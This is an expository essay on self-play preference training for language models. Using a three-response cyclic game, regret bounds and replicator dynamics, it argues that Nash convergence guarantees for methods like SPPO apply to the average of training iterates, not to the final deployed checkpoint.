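# Why Nash guarantees for the average policy do not cover the language model that is deployed

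## The preference game and the policies that play it

A large language model first learns to continue text and then learns which of its answers people like. In this second stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people or another model judge which is better, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behaviour) to make the winning answers more likely. Some methods repeat this over many rounds, with the model competing against its own current version, and treat this self-play as a two-player game. Their theoretical support is a convergence theorem from game theory. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, prove a version for their method, SPPO, in which the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no rival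 beats more than half the time. Developers instead deploy one network, usually the last, and the theorem does not limit how badly that network can lose to a rival. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) remarks that practitioners do not use the average, and *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play in two-player games, describes the same habit of keeping the last network in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

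### Policies, win rates and the value of the game

For each prompt x, a policy π is a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability of response y. A policy may always give the same response. The game also needs a preference, P(y beats y′), which is the probability that a judge who sees the prompt and both responses picks y. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this way of training language models, interprets this preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) add up to one, and P(y beats y) is one half.

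In experiments, the judge is usually a model. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that compares two answers to an instruction. Any Nash guarantee then applies to that judge's preferences, and to people's preferences only to the extent that the judge reproduces them.

Let two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt. The win rate of π against π′ is the average of P(y beats y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′:

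P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y beats y′), summed over all pairs of responses.

With many prompts, the win rate also averages over them. Both players always answer the same prompt, so a player who can choose any policy can decide how to respond to each prompt separately. Munos and colleagues therefore omit the prompt from their notation when they analyse their algorithm, without loss of generality.

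In the preference game, each of two players chooses a policy and receives its win rate against the other's policy. The two payoffs add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and swapping seats only swaps the payoffs. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, such a game has a value, a payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can keep the first from exceeding. Because the game is symmetric, both players can guarantee the same payoff, and since the two payoffs add up to one, the value is one half.

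A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because the game is symmetric, a single policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy is enough to describe an equilibrium. At least one such policy always exists. Researchers call it the von Neumann winner in work on bandit problems and the maximal lottery in work on voting. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) gives both names and uses the same game to rank AI agents.

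Most policies fall short of this, and the excess win rate measures by how much. It is the win rate of the best opponent against the policy, minus one half:

excess win rate of π = max over y of P(y beats π) − 1/2.

The maximum can be taken over single responses, because a rival policy's win rate is a weighted average of the win rates of the responses it produces and so cannot exceed the best of them. The excess win rate is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Papers measure it on different scales. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a "duality gap" that is twice the excess win rate. Ma and colleagues subtract the probability of losing from the probability of winning, which moves the value of the game from one half to zero and turns a win rate of 0.6 into a payoff of 0.2.

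### How consistent people add up to a circle

The preference game would add little if judges ranked responses on a single scale. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, assumes that they do. Its reward model gives every response a score, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). These preferences are transitive, so if b usually beats a and c usually beats b, then c usually beats a.

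Groups of people can violate this even when each person is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses, in which each person scores every response and prefers the one with the higher score.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Only the order within a row matters. Persons 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, persons 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. If the judge is drawn at random from the three, each of these preferences therefore holds with probability 2/3. Preferences that run in a circle like this are intransitive. No reward model can express them, because it would have to score response 1 above response 2, response 2 above response 3, and response 3 above response 1. Swamy, Dann and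 colleagues (2024) make this point about a similar circle in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers can still fit a reward model to such data, but a small change in the data can greatly change the policy trained on its scores. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people each hold one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 prefers 3 to 2. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium writes each response a third of the time. If type 1 is one percentage point rarer than a third, and the other two types are each half a point more common, the best-fitting reward model scores response 1 slightly highest. A policy that maximises the reward then writes only response 1, although response 2 beats it about 66 percent of the time. If type 1 is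 instead one point more common than a third, the policy writes only response 2. In the first case the equilibrium barely moves, to about 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 percent for responses 1, 2 and 3.

A response that beats every other response more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner. When a prompt has one, always writing it is the only equilibrium, because any policy that sometimes writes something else loses to it more than half the time. The difference between the average policy and the final policy can therefore matter most on prompts without a Condorcet winner. How common those prompts are is an empirical question.

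### A game with three responses

Liu and colleagues test training algorithms on a small game that allows exact calculation. It has three responses, a, b and c, and the preferences among them form a cycle with unequal margins: b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The table gives the win rate of the row response against the column response.

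| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each response loses to another one most of the time. A policy that always writes a loses to b 90 percent of the time, so b's excess win rate over 50 percent is 0.4. A policy that always writes b loses to c equally often. Always writing c is slightly better, because it loses to a only 80 percent of the time, an excess of 0.3.

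To find the equilibrium, write p, q and r for the probabilities that a policy gives to a, b and c. Against this policy, response a gains 0.3 above one half whenever it meets c and loses 0.4 whenever it meets b, so its win rate exceeds one half by 0.3r − 0.4q. The same sum for b gives 0.4p − 0.4r, and for c it gives 0.4q − 0.3p. At an equilibrium none of the three may be positive. The conditions are therefore 3r ≤ 4q, p ≤ r and 4q ≤ 3p, which join into one chain:

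3r ≤ 4q ≤ 3p ≤ 3r.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. That forces p = r and q = 3p/4, and since the probabilities add up to one, the policy must be (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). The game has no other equilibrium. As a check, response a wins against this policy with probability (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 4)/11 = 5.5/11, exactly one half, and the sums for b and c also come to 5.5/11. Every mix of the three responses therefore ties with the equilibrium policy, including the policy that always writes a. The equilibrium policy would beat a fourth response that lost to all three.

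Policies near the equilibrium do nearly as well. The policy that writes each response a third of the time has an excess win rate of about 0.03, and the best reply to it is c. Liu and colleagues start their simulations from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Response c beats that policy 64 percent of the time, so the policy's excess win rate is 0.14.

Convergence results often use a second yardstick, the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far one distribution is from another:

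KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on the order of the arguments. It is 0.122 nats from the equilibrium to the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and 0.126 nats in the other direction. An inequality in Chen and colleagues limits a policy's excess win rate to at most the square root of k/2, where k is the divergence in nats from an equilibrium to the policy. For the starting policy that bound is 0.25, well above the true 0.14. A large divergence need not mean a large loss. The divergence from the equilibrium to a policy that writes a and c half the time each and never writes b is infinite, yet that policy's excess win rate is 0.15.

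### How a language model holds a policy

In the three-response game a policy is a list of three numbers. A language model cannot keep such a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The model instead builds each response one token at a time. The network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to one, a sampler draws the next token from these probabilities, and the process repeats until the draw is a special end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

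π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model is a policy in the sense that it assigns a probability to each possible response, found by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. For example, a response of two tokens and an end marker, with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, has probability 0.27. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a language model as a probability distribution over all strings.

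How a language model chooses tokens affects which policy it plays in the preference game. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that language models typically sample from their probabilities, whereas an image classifier takes the top score. A language model that always took the most probable token would write one fixed response to each prompt, and where preferences form a cycle, any fixed response loses to some other response.

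Swamy and colleagues argue that nobody needs to keep a whole collection of policies, because a weighted average of them is a single policy with the same win rates. This assumes that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The set of all distributions over responses is convex. But a network's weights determine the response probabilities through many layers of nonlinear functions with an exponential at the end, so the set of distributions it can produce as its weights vary is not guaranteed to be convex. There may therefore be no setting of the weights that produces the averaged policy.

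### Four things that "average" can mean

An iterate is the policy from one round of training, and a checkpoint is its saved weights. A developer can average a series of checkpoints in at least four different ways.

- The mixture picks one checkpoint at random and lets it write the whole response, so that each response's probability is the plain average of its probabilities under the checkpoints.
- Equal mixing of next-token probabilities, which Fu and colleagues describe as the conventional way to combine language models, averages the checkpoints' probabilities afresh at every token and samples from the result.
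- The geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales, as Munos and colleagues do with the current and the initial policy to form an opponent for training.
- Weight averaging averages the numerical parameters themselves and yields one ordinary network, as in Nash-EMA, a variant from Munos and colleagues that keeps a moving average of past weights.

In general these produce four different policies, and the convergence theorem is about the mixture.

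In the three-response game, a mixture of checkpoints can be a Nash equilibrium even when every checkpoint in it is easy to beat. Suppose a training run lasts eleven rounds, and the model always writes a in four rounds, always b in three and always c in four. The mixture of the eleven checkpoints is then exactly (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), the Nash equilibrium, with an excess win rate of zero. But each checkpoint alone, including the eleventh, which the developer deploys, loses to some response at least 80 percent of the time.

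## What the convergence theorem proves, and for which policy

The eleven-round run above is an invented example in which each response appears in exactly the right number of rounds. In the runs that the convergence theorem covers, a fixed rule instead determines each round's policy from the previous one. If the run is long enough and the steps are small enough, the mixture of all the iterates comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and only one of them uses the average.

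### The update rule

The rule is multiplicative weights, which also goes by the names Hedge and exponential weights. In round t the current policy πₜ plays against itself, and every response y receives a score, its win rate P(y beats πₜ). The next policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score, then divides by a constant Zₜ so that the probabilities add up to one:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η P(y beats πₜ)) / Zₜ.

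The step size is η (eta). In the three-response game, against the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), response a wins 39 percent of the time, b 46 percent and c 64 percent. One update with η = 1 changes the policy to about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), raising the probability of c and lowering the other two.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule in another form. The next policy maximises its win rate against πₜ minus 1/η times its KL divergence from πₜ, where η is the step size. A smaller step size increases the KL penalty, so the policy changes less.

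Without the penalty, each policy would be the best reply to the one before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that this greedy strategy is unstable. In the three-response game, it does not solve the game even on average. The best reply to the starting policy is c, the best reply to c is a, to a is b, and to b is c again. The mixture of all these policies settles at one third for each response, and c beats that mixture 53 percent of the time, so a longer run does not help.

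### Regret

Regret is how much more the best fixed response would have won over the whole run than the policies actually played:

regret = max over y of [P(y beats π₁) + … + P(y beats π_T)] − [P(π₁ beats π₁) + … + P(π_T beats π_T)].

T is the number of rounds. In the greedy run, c would have won 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.6 games on average in each cycle of a, b and c, while the policies that were played won 1.5 against themselves. Regret therefore grows by 0.1 every three rounds without end. Regret is zero in the eleven-round run because every fixed response would have won exactly 5.5 games.

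Multiplicative weights keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. With N possible responses and a first policy that gives each of them probability 1/N,

regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

*Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) states the bound in this form, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) credits it to a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The term ln N/η grows as the step size η shrinks, because the policy is slower to leave its uninformed start, while ηT/8 grows with η because larger steps make the policy overreact to the latest opponent.

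Bounds of this kind hold for any sequence of opponents. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire let the opponent choose its move after seeing the learner's policy, and the learner still does nearly as well as the best fixed choice. They used this result to give a new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem and to solve games approximately by averaging the policies that the learner played. Wu and colleagues build on Freund and Schapire's journal paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), for SPPO.

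### From regret to the mixture

In self-play the opponent in each round is the learner's own current policy, which makes the proof short. Let W(y) be the sum of y's win rates against all T policies. Each round multiplies y's probability by the exponential of η times its win rate and divides by Zₜ. If π_last is the policy that comes out of the final update, then

ln π_last(y) = ln π₁(y) + η W(y) − (ln Z₁ + … + ln Z_T).

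A probability is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero, and therefore

η W(y) ≤ ln(1/π₁(y)) + ln Z₁ + … + ln Z_T.

The constants Zₜ remain. Each is the average of exp(η × win rate) over the responses that πₜ writes. For numbers between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits the logarithm of such an average to η times the mean plus η²/8. The mean win rate here is that of πₜ against itself, which is always exactly one half. In the example above, 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.5. Every ln Zₜ is therefore at most η/2 + η²/8. Substituting this and dividing by η gives

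W(y) − T/2 ≤ ln(1/π₁(y))/η + ηT/8.

Each policy in the run scores 1/2 against itself, for a total of T/2 over T rounds, so for the best y the left side is the regret. With a uniform start, ln(1/π₁(y)) is ln N, and the inequality is the regret bound again. The argument so far has not used the average policy.

The average comes in through linearity. Write π̄ for the mixture of π₁ to π_T. Then

P(y beats π₁) + … + P(y beats π_T) = T × P(y beats π̄).

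The equation holds because y's win rate against a policy is a weighted sum over the responses that the policy writes, with the policy's own probabilities as the weights. Adding the win rates against T policies amounts to adding those probabilities response by response, and the sums divided by T are the probabilities of the mixture. Dividing the regret bound by T then gives

excess win rate of π̄ ≤ ln N/(ηT) + η/8.

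The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, when η = √(8 ln N / T). With that step size,

excess win rate of π̄ ≤ √(ln N / (2T)).

Under the average-iterate guarantee, the mixture of the run's policies approaches an equilibrium as the run grows longer, and the developer can work out in advance how long the run must be to get close enough.

### Why the guarantee stops at the average

The regret bound limits the sum of T win rates, but not any single term. A response can beat the last policy 90 percent of the time if it did badly enough in other rounds. Each round's policy may also have a different worst opponent. The mixture's excess win rate is never larger than the average of the iterates' excess win rates, because a rival of the mixture must pick one response for all rounds, while rivals of the separate iterates can change response each round. Good iterates therefore make a good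 mixture, but the eleven-round run shows that a good mixture can contain bad iterates.

The formula for π_last makes the problem more concrete. Replacing W(y) by T × P(y beats π̄) shows that, up to rescaling,

π_last(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(ηT P(y beats π̄)).

The last policy is thus the starting policy tilted towards responses that beat the mixture, and the strength of the tilt, ηT, grows with the length of the run. In the three-response game with a uniform start, 5,500 rounds and the matching step size of 0.04, ηT is 220. Suppose one response wins 51 percent of the time against the mixture and another wins 50 percent. The mixture could then be within 0.01 of an equilibrium, yet the last policy would write the first response about nine times as often as the second. Longer runs do not fix this, because they shrink the differences in win rate against the mixture only about as fast as they strengthen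 the tilt. The next section shows that the iterates circle the equilibrium.

A developer who picks one checkpoint at random and deploys it permanently keeps part of the guarantee. A fixed rival's win rate against the deployed network, averaged over the random choice, equals its win rate against the mixture. This holds only if the rival does not know which checkpoint was drawn. Once the network is public, a rival can study it and choose a reply that beats it. Deploying the last checkpoint involves no random draw, so even this weaker guarantee does not apply.

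Prompts with a Condorcet winner are an exception. Swamy and colleagues analyse the case in which the winner beats every other response by some margin and no two of the remaining responses differ by more than that margin. Under multiplicative weights, the probabilities of all the other responses then shrink exponentially, so the last policy concentrates on the winner and is itself close to an equilibrium. The mixture also converges faster, at roughly 1/T instead of 1/√T. Their bound for this case is proportional to the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for language.

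### One learner instead of two

The usual way to learn a solution to a two-player game is to train two policies against each other, one for each player, and average each player's policies over training separately. Training two opposed networks is often unstable, and two large language models take up twice the memory of one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy is enough to solve the preference game.

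The argument starts both players from the same policy. Each comparison has a score from −1 to 1, and swapping the two players only flips its sign, so players with identical policies also face identical losses. If both players apply the same update rule, they have the same policy in the next round and, by induction, in every later round. This also holds for a randomized rule if both players use the same random numbers. The developer can therefore leave out the second player and let one policy play against itself.

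The theorem concerns the average of the single learner's policies. On Swamy and colleagues' scale, this average policy's distance from equilibrium is at most 2/T times the regret. In win rates, the mixture's excess win rate is at most the regret divided by T, as in the derivation above. The theorem holds for multiplicative weights and any other learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T, including ordinary gradient descent, provided that the set of available policies is convex.

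The corresponding theorem for SPPO is narrower. Wu and colleagues assume multiplicative weights with a step size of order 1/√T and training that solves each update exactly. The "mixture policy" of rounds 1 to T then has a duality gap (twice the excess win rate) of order 1/√T. Their proof applies the 1999 result, which allows any opponents, to the case where each round's opponent is the learner's own policy.

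The mixture of T rounds includes the starting model, with the same weight as each trained model, but not the policy that the T-th update produces. A developer who runs three updates and deploys the result is therefore using a model outside the three-round mixture. A four-round mixture would include it, with a weight of one quarter.

Researchers handle the step from the theorem to the deployed model differently. The theoretical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the mixture, but the practical version returns whichever iterate did best on validation data. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, prove a guarantee for the mixture but use the last policy, a choice they call consistent with common practice. They acknowledge that the last iterate may not converge in their game. Later papers sometimes leave out that a guarantee holds for the average policy. For example, *RSPO* (2025),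 a paper on adding regularisation to self-play, states that "SPPO converges to the NE" (the Nash equilibrium). Liu and colleagues are more exact and list SPPO among the methods that converge only on average.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

Solving the bound for T gives the number of rounds that guarantees an excess win rate of ε:

T = ln N / (2ε²).

For three responses, ln N is about 1.1, so reducing the excess to 0.01 takes about 5,500 rounds, while reducing it to 0.05 takes about 220. Halving the excess takes four times as many rounds.

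A language model has far too many possible responses for a uniform start, and developers instead begin with a model that already writes sensible text. The derivation still holds if ln(1/π₁(y)) replaces ln N, where π₁ is the starting model and y is the best counter-response to the mixture. This term is larger the less likely the starting model was to write y. For example, suppose y has 200 tokens and the starting model gave them an average surprise of 1 nat each, which corresponds to a probability of about 37 percent per token. The whole response then has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, and ln(1/π₁(y)) is 200.

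| What the rival writes | Nats | Rounds for 0.05 | Rounds for 0.01 | Bound after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three responses, uniform start | 1.1 | 220 | 5,500 | 0.43 |
| A kind of answer that the starting model writes 1% of the time | 4.6 | 920 | 23,000 | 0.88 |
| One particular 200-token response, 1 nat per token | 200 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.8 |
| One particular 200-token response, uniform start over 50,000 tokens | 2,164 | 433,000 | 10.8 million | 19 |

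An excess win rate can never be more than 0.5, because a win rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 5.8 gives no information. In the 200-nat case, the bound falls below 0.5 only after 400 rounds, and Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds.

The row for a kind of answer is more favourable because the rival can be a whole class of answers instead of a single response. If the rival draws from the class in the proportions in which the starting model writes those answers, the KL divergence in the bound, from the starting model to the rival, is the logarithm of one over the class's total probability. This is 4.6 nats for a class that makes up 1 percent of the starting model's answers. The bound then limits the class's average win rate, although its best member may win more often. Even so, with three rounds the bound falls below 0.5 only for classes that the starting model already writes more than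 about 22 percent of the time.

The constants also depend on which version of the proof one uses. The bound above needs 5,500 rounds, while Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound needs about 22,000. The simpler derivation in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also needs about 22,000, because it has ηT/2 in place of ηT/8. The book leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise. To use the best fixed step size, the developer must know T before training starts. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a step size that shrinks over the rounds and works for every T. Its regret bound of √(T ln N) doubles the required rounds in the same example from 5,500 to about 11,000.

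That paper also notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case. Self-play is easier than the worst case because the opponent changes only as fast as the learner does. Zhang and colleagues exploit this in their 2025 method, ONPO, which uses each round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. The bound on the duality gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so doubling the number of rounds halves it. Convergence is faster, but the theorem still applies to the uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds.

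For SPPO, the phrase "of order 1/√T" also omits a large factor. In their proof, Wu and colleagues set the step size to L/√T, where L is the largest value of ln(1/π₁(y)) over all possible responses, however improbable. They describe the related term in their bound as a "(large) constant". One part of the bound is L/(4√T). Even if L were only 200, that part alone would need a million rounds to fall to 0.05, because the bound grows with L rather than √L.

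### The step size and the exact update

The theorem gives a useful bound only when the steps are small. In the 200-nat illustration, the best step size is 0.2 for a run of 40,000 rounds and 0.04 for a million. Wu and colleagues set the step size η to 1,000 in their experiments. At that value, the η/8 term in the bound is 125, so the bound would not be useful even for a much longer run.

Suppose we run three exact updates with η = 1,000 in the three-response game, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The first update puts practically all the probability on c, which had the highest score. Response a wins 80 percent of the time against a policy that always writes c, which is enough to give it the highest total score over the first two rounds, so the second update switches to a. Response b beats a 90 percent of the time, but its earlier scores were too low for one good round to make up the difference,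 so the third update stays with a. The mixture of the three policies that played is about (0.40, 0.17, 0.43), and its excess win rate is only 0.06. But the policy after the third update always writes a, and b beats it 90 percent of the time.

SPPO training does not solve the updates exactly, so its networks do not jump around in this way. To avoid estimating the constant Zₜ, Wu and colleagues replace its logarithm with η/2. The network is then trained to change the log-probability of each sampled response by η × (win rate − ½). With η = 1,000, a response that wins 51 percent of the time should become about 22,000 times more likely. One that wins 70 percent of the time should gain 200 nats, which would take the 200-token response in the illustration from a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ to certainty in a single round. Several responses to the same prompt cannot all become certain. More generally, the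 target probabilities add up to more than one whenever the win rates differ, so no policy can meet all of them.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant for a case in which every comparison is a sure win or a sure loss with equal chance, so that over many samples all responses tie. If the judge instead ranks the responses in a strict order, the correct value at η = 1,000 is about 993, not 500. In practice the network moves only part of the way. Each round is one pass over about 20,000 prompts, and the network learns from two responses per prompt, the best and the worst of five samples. How far it moves presumably depends on this short training at least as much as on η.

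A small error in the updates would not ruin the guarantee. If the win rates behind every update are wrong by at most δ, for every response in every round, the same derivation holds with an extra 2δ in the bound on the mixture's excess win rate. An error of 0.05 could therefore add up to 0.1, and more rounds would not remove it. With five samples per prompt, a single estimate can easily be off by more than 0.05. Its standard deviation is about 0.2 when comparisons are nearly certain wins or losses and the response beats half of its rivals. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but systematic ones do not, such as those from a judge that favours long answers or a network that learns nothing about the responses it never sampled. Wu and colleagues list two such requirements as limits of their theory: the network must be expressive enough, and the generated data must cover the input space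 well.

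## Why each round's policy circles the equilibrium

In the three-response game, b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, each by a wide margin. While the model writes a often, b wins most of its comparisons, so training makes b more common. That raises c's win rate, and once c is common, a starts to win again. Each update depends only on the current policy, so a response keeps becoming more common until the response that beats it is common too. By then the policy has overshot the equilibrium, so it circles the equilibrium instead of settling there.

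### One update, then a whole lap

An update depends on each response's advantage, which is its win rate against the current policy minus one half. The largest advantage is the policy's excess win rate. Against the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the advantages are −0.11 for a, −0.04 for b and +0.14 for c.

With a step size of 1, the update multiplies the three probabilities by e^−0.11, e^−0.04 and e^0.14. The products sum to 1.0046, and dividing by that sum gives the policy (0.178, 0.478, 0.343) from the previous section. Using advantages instead of win rates multiplies every factor by the same constant, which cancels in the division.

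The new policy is slightly harder to beat, with c's advantage down from 0.140 to 0.138. But it is farther from the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), with the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy up from 0.1220 to 0.1267 nats. Repeating the update gives the path in the table.

| Updates | a | b | c | Best reply | Excess win rate | KL from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | c | 0.14 | 0.122 |
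| 9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | a | 0.13 | 0.169 |
| 22 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.17 | b | 0.21 | 0.235 |
| 33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.16 | c | 0.22 | 0.326 |

One lap around the equilibrium takes about 34 updates. By the end, the policy again writes mostly b, and c is about to become the most common, but the policy is more lopsided than at the start. The excess win rate averages 0.15 over the lap and never falls below 0.07. The mixture of the lap's 34 policies is about (0.38, 0.27, 0.35), close to the equilibrium, with an excess win rate of only 0.015.

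### Why the divergence can only rise

The outward movement follows from a short calculation. Let π* be an equilibrium policy and let zₜ be the sum by which the update divides, 1.0046 in the example. Each update changes the logarithm of y's probability by η times y's advantage, minus ln zₜ. Averaging this change over the responses that π* writes, and reversing the sign, gives the change in KL divergence:

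KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π* ‖ πₜ) = ln zₜ − η [P(π* beats πₜ) − 1/2].

Suppose the equilibrium π* gives every response a positive probability, as it does in the three-response game. No response wins more than half the time against π*. The win rate of π* against itself is exactly one half, and it is an average of all the responses' win rates against π*, so none of them can be below one half either. Every policy therefore ties with π*, the bracket is zero, and the divergence changes by exactly ln zₜ.

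zₜ is the average of exp(η × advantage) over responses sampled from πₜ. By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The average advantage is zero, because a policy ties with itself, so zₜ is at least 1. It equals 1 only if every response has the same advantage. That shared advantage must be zero, so πₜ is already an equilibrium. The divergence therefore rises in every round that starts from any other policy, whatever the step size.

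For small steps, the rise is about η²/2 times the variance of the advantages. In the worked update the variance is 0.0091, so the estimate is 0.0046, which matches ln 1.0046.

In the three-response game, the rising divergence also sets a minimum for the excess win rate. Moving away from the equilibrium along any straight line raises both. Among all policies with a divergence of 0.122, the lowest excess win rate is about 0.058. A run that starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) can therefore never produce a policy with a smaller excess, no matter how long it lasts or how the developer sets the steps.

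### Smaller steps and the closed orbit

Halving the step size doubles the number of updates in a lap and cuts the rise per update to about a quarter, so the policy drifts outward about half as far per lap. In the limit of very small steps, the update becomes a differential equation:

d/dt ln π(y) = P(y beats π) − 1/2.

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, where π(y) is the share of a population that has trait y. The policy now stays exactly on a curve of constant KL divergence. In the three-response game, the product a⁴ × b³ × c⁴ of the probabilities therefore never changes. On the curve through (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the probabilities of a and c each swing between 0.16 and 0.61, while that of b swings between 0.10 and 0.52. The excess win rate varies between 0.06 and 0.16.

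The policy spirals outward instead of following a closed curve, much as someone walking round a circle in straight steps drifts away from it. Each step follows the tangent and so ends slightly outside the circle. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplicative weights as a forward Euler discretisation (the straight-step approximation) of a continuous flow. It also studies a variant with a correction term that moves the policy inward.

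Shrinking the steps during training does not bring the policy back to the equilibrium. The total outward drift depends on the sum of the squared step sizes. If the step in round t is proportional to 1/√t, that sum grows without limit, and so does the divergence. If the step is proportional to 1/t, the sum stays finite, and the policy keeps circling near a fixed orbit, more and more slowly.

### Why the mixture still settles

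Comparing any two responses y and y′ in the previous section's formula for the last policy gives

P(y beats π̄) − P(y′ beats π̄) = [change in ln(π(y)/π(y′)) over the run] / (ηT),

where π̄ is again the mixture of the T policies. If the policy keeps circling at a bounded distance, its probability ratios stay within fixed limits, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the run grows. All responses then win equally often against the mixture. Since the mixture ties with itself, that common win rate must be one half, and the mixture is an equilibrium. On a closed orbit the ratios return exactly to their initial values after each lap, so the average over a full lap is exactly (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

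The 5,500-round run from the previous section, which uses the recommended step size of 0.04, shows the gap between the mixture and the individual policies. It starts from the uniform policy, which is already close to the equilibrium, with a divergence of 0.0086. A lap near the equilibrium takes about 750 rounds, so the policy goes round about seven times, and its divergence grows to about 0.0125. The regret bound guarantees that the mixture's excess win rate is at most 0.01, and by the formula above the true figure is below 0.002. Every individual policy in the run has an excess of at least 0.016, and the last one has an excess between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on where in its lap the run stops.

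By the same formula, each new policy late in a run is close to a best reply to the mixture, so adding it moves the mixture slightly toward that best reply. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat prove a continuous-time version of this in *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*. They show that the time average of the replicator equation approximately follows the path of a population that keeps switching to its best reply.

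### Games with more than three responses

With three responses, a policy has only two free probabilities, and the fixed divergence confines it to a single curve, so its orbit is a closed loop. In games with more responses, the fixed divergence no longer confines the policy to one curve, and the known result is a weaker kind of return.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies two players in a zero-sum game who learn in continuous time. Each player maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty, and the replicator equation is the case with an entropy penalty. If some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

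The first part of the proof describes each player's policy by the differences between the total scores of its responses, and shows that the motion preserves volume in these coordinates. A ball of starting points can therefore change shape but never shrink to a point. The second part shows that a certain quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the path inside a bounded region. For multiplicative weights, this quantity amounts to the players' summed KL divergence from the equilibrium. Poincaré's theorem then implies that almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

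This result does not guarantee recurrence in self-play, because it holds only for "almost every" starting point, and the pairs in which both players hold the same policy are a small enough set to be excluded. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) analyses a single policy that plays against itself. It proves that recurrence holds exactly when the game has an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, and that when such a game has three responses, every path is a closed loop. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) extends recurrence to some games whose payoffs change as the players learn, and finds that the time averages still converge to the equilibrium.

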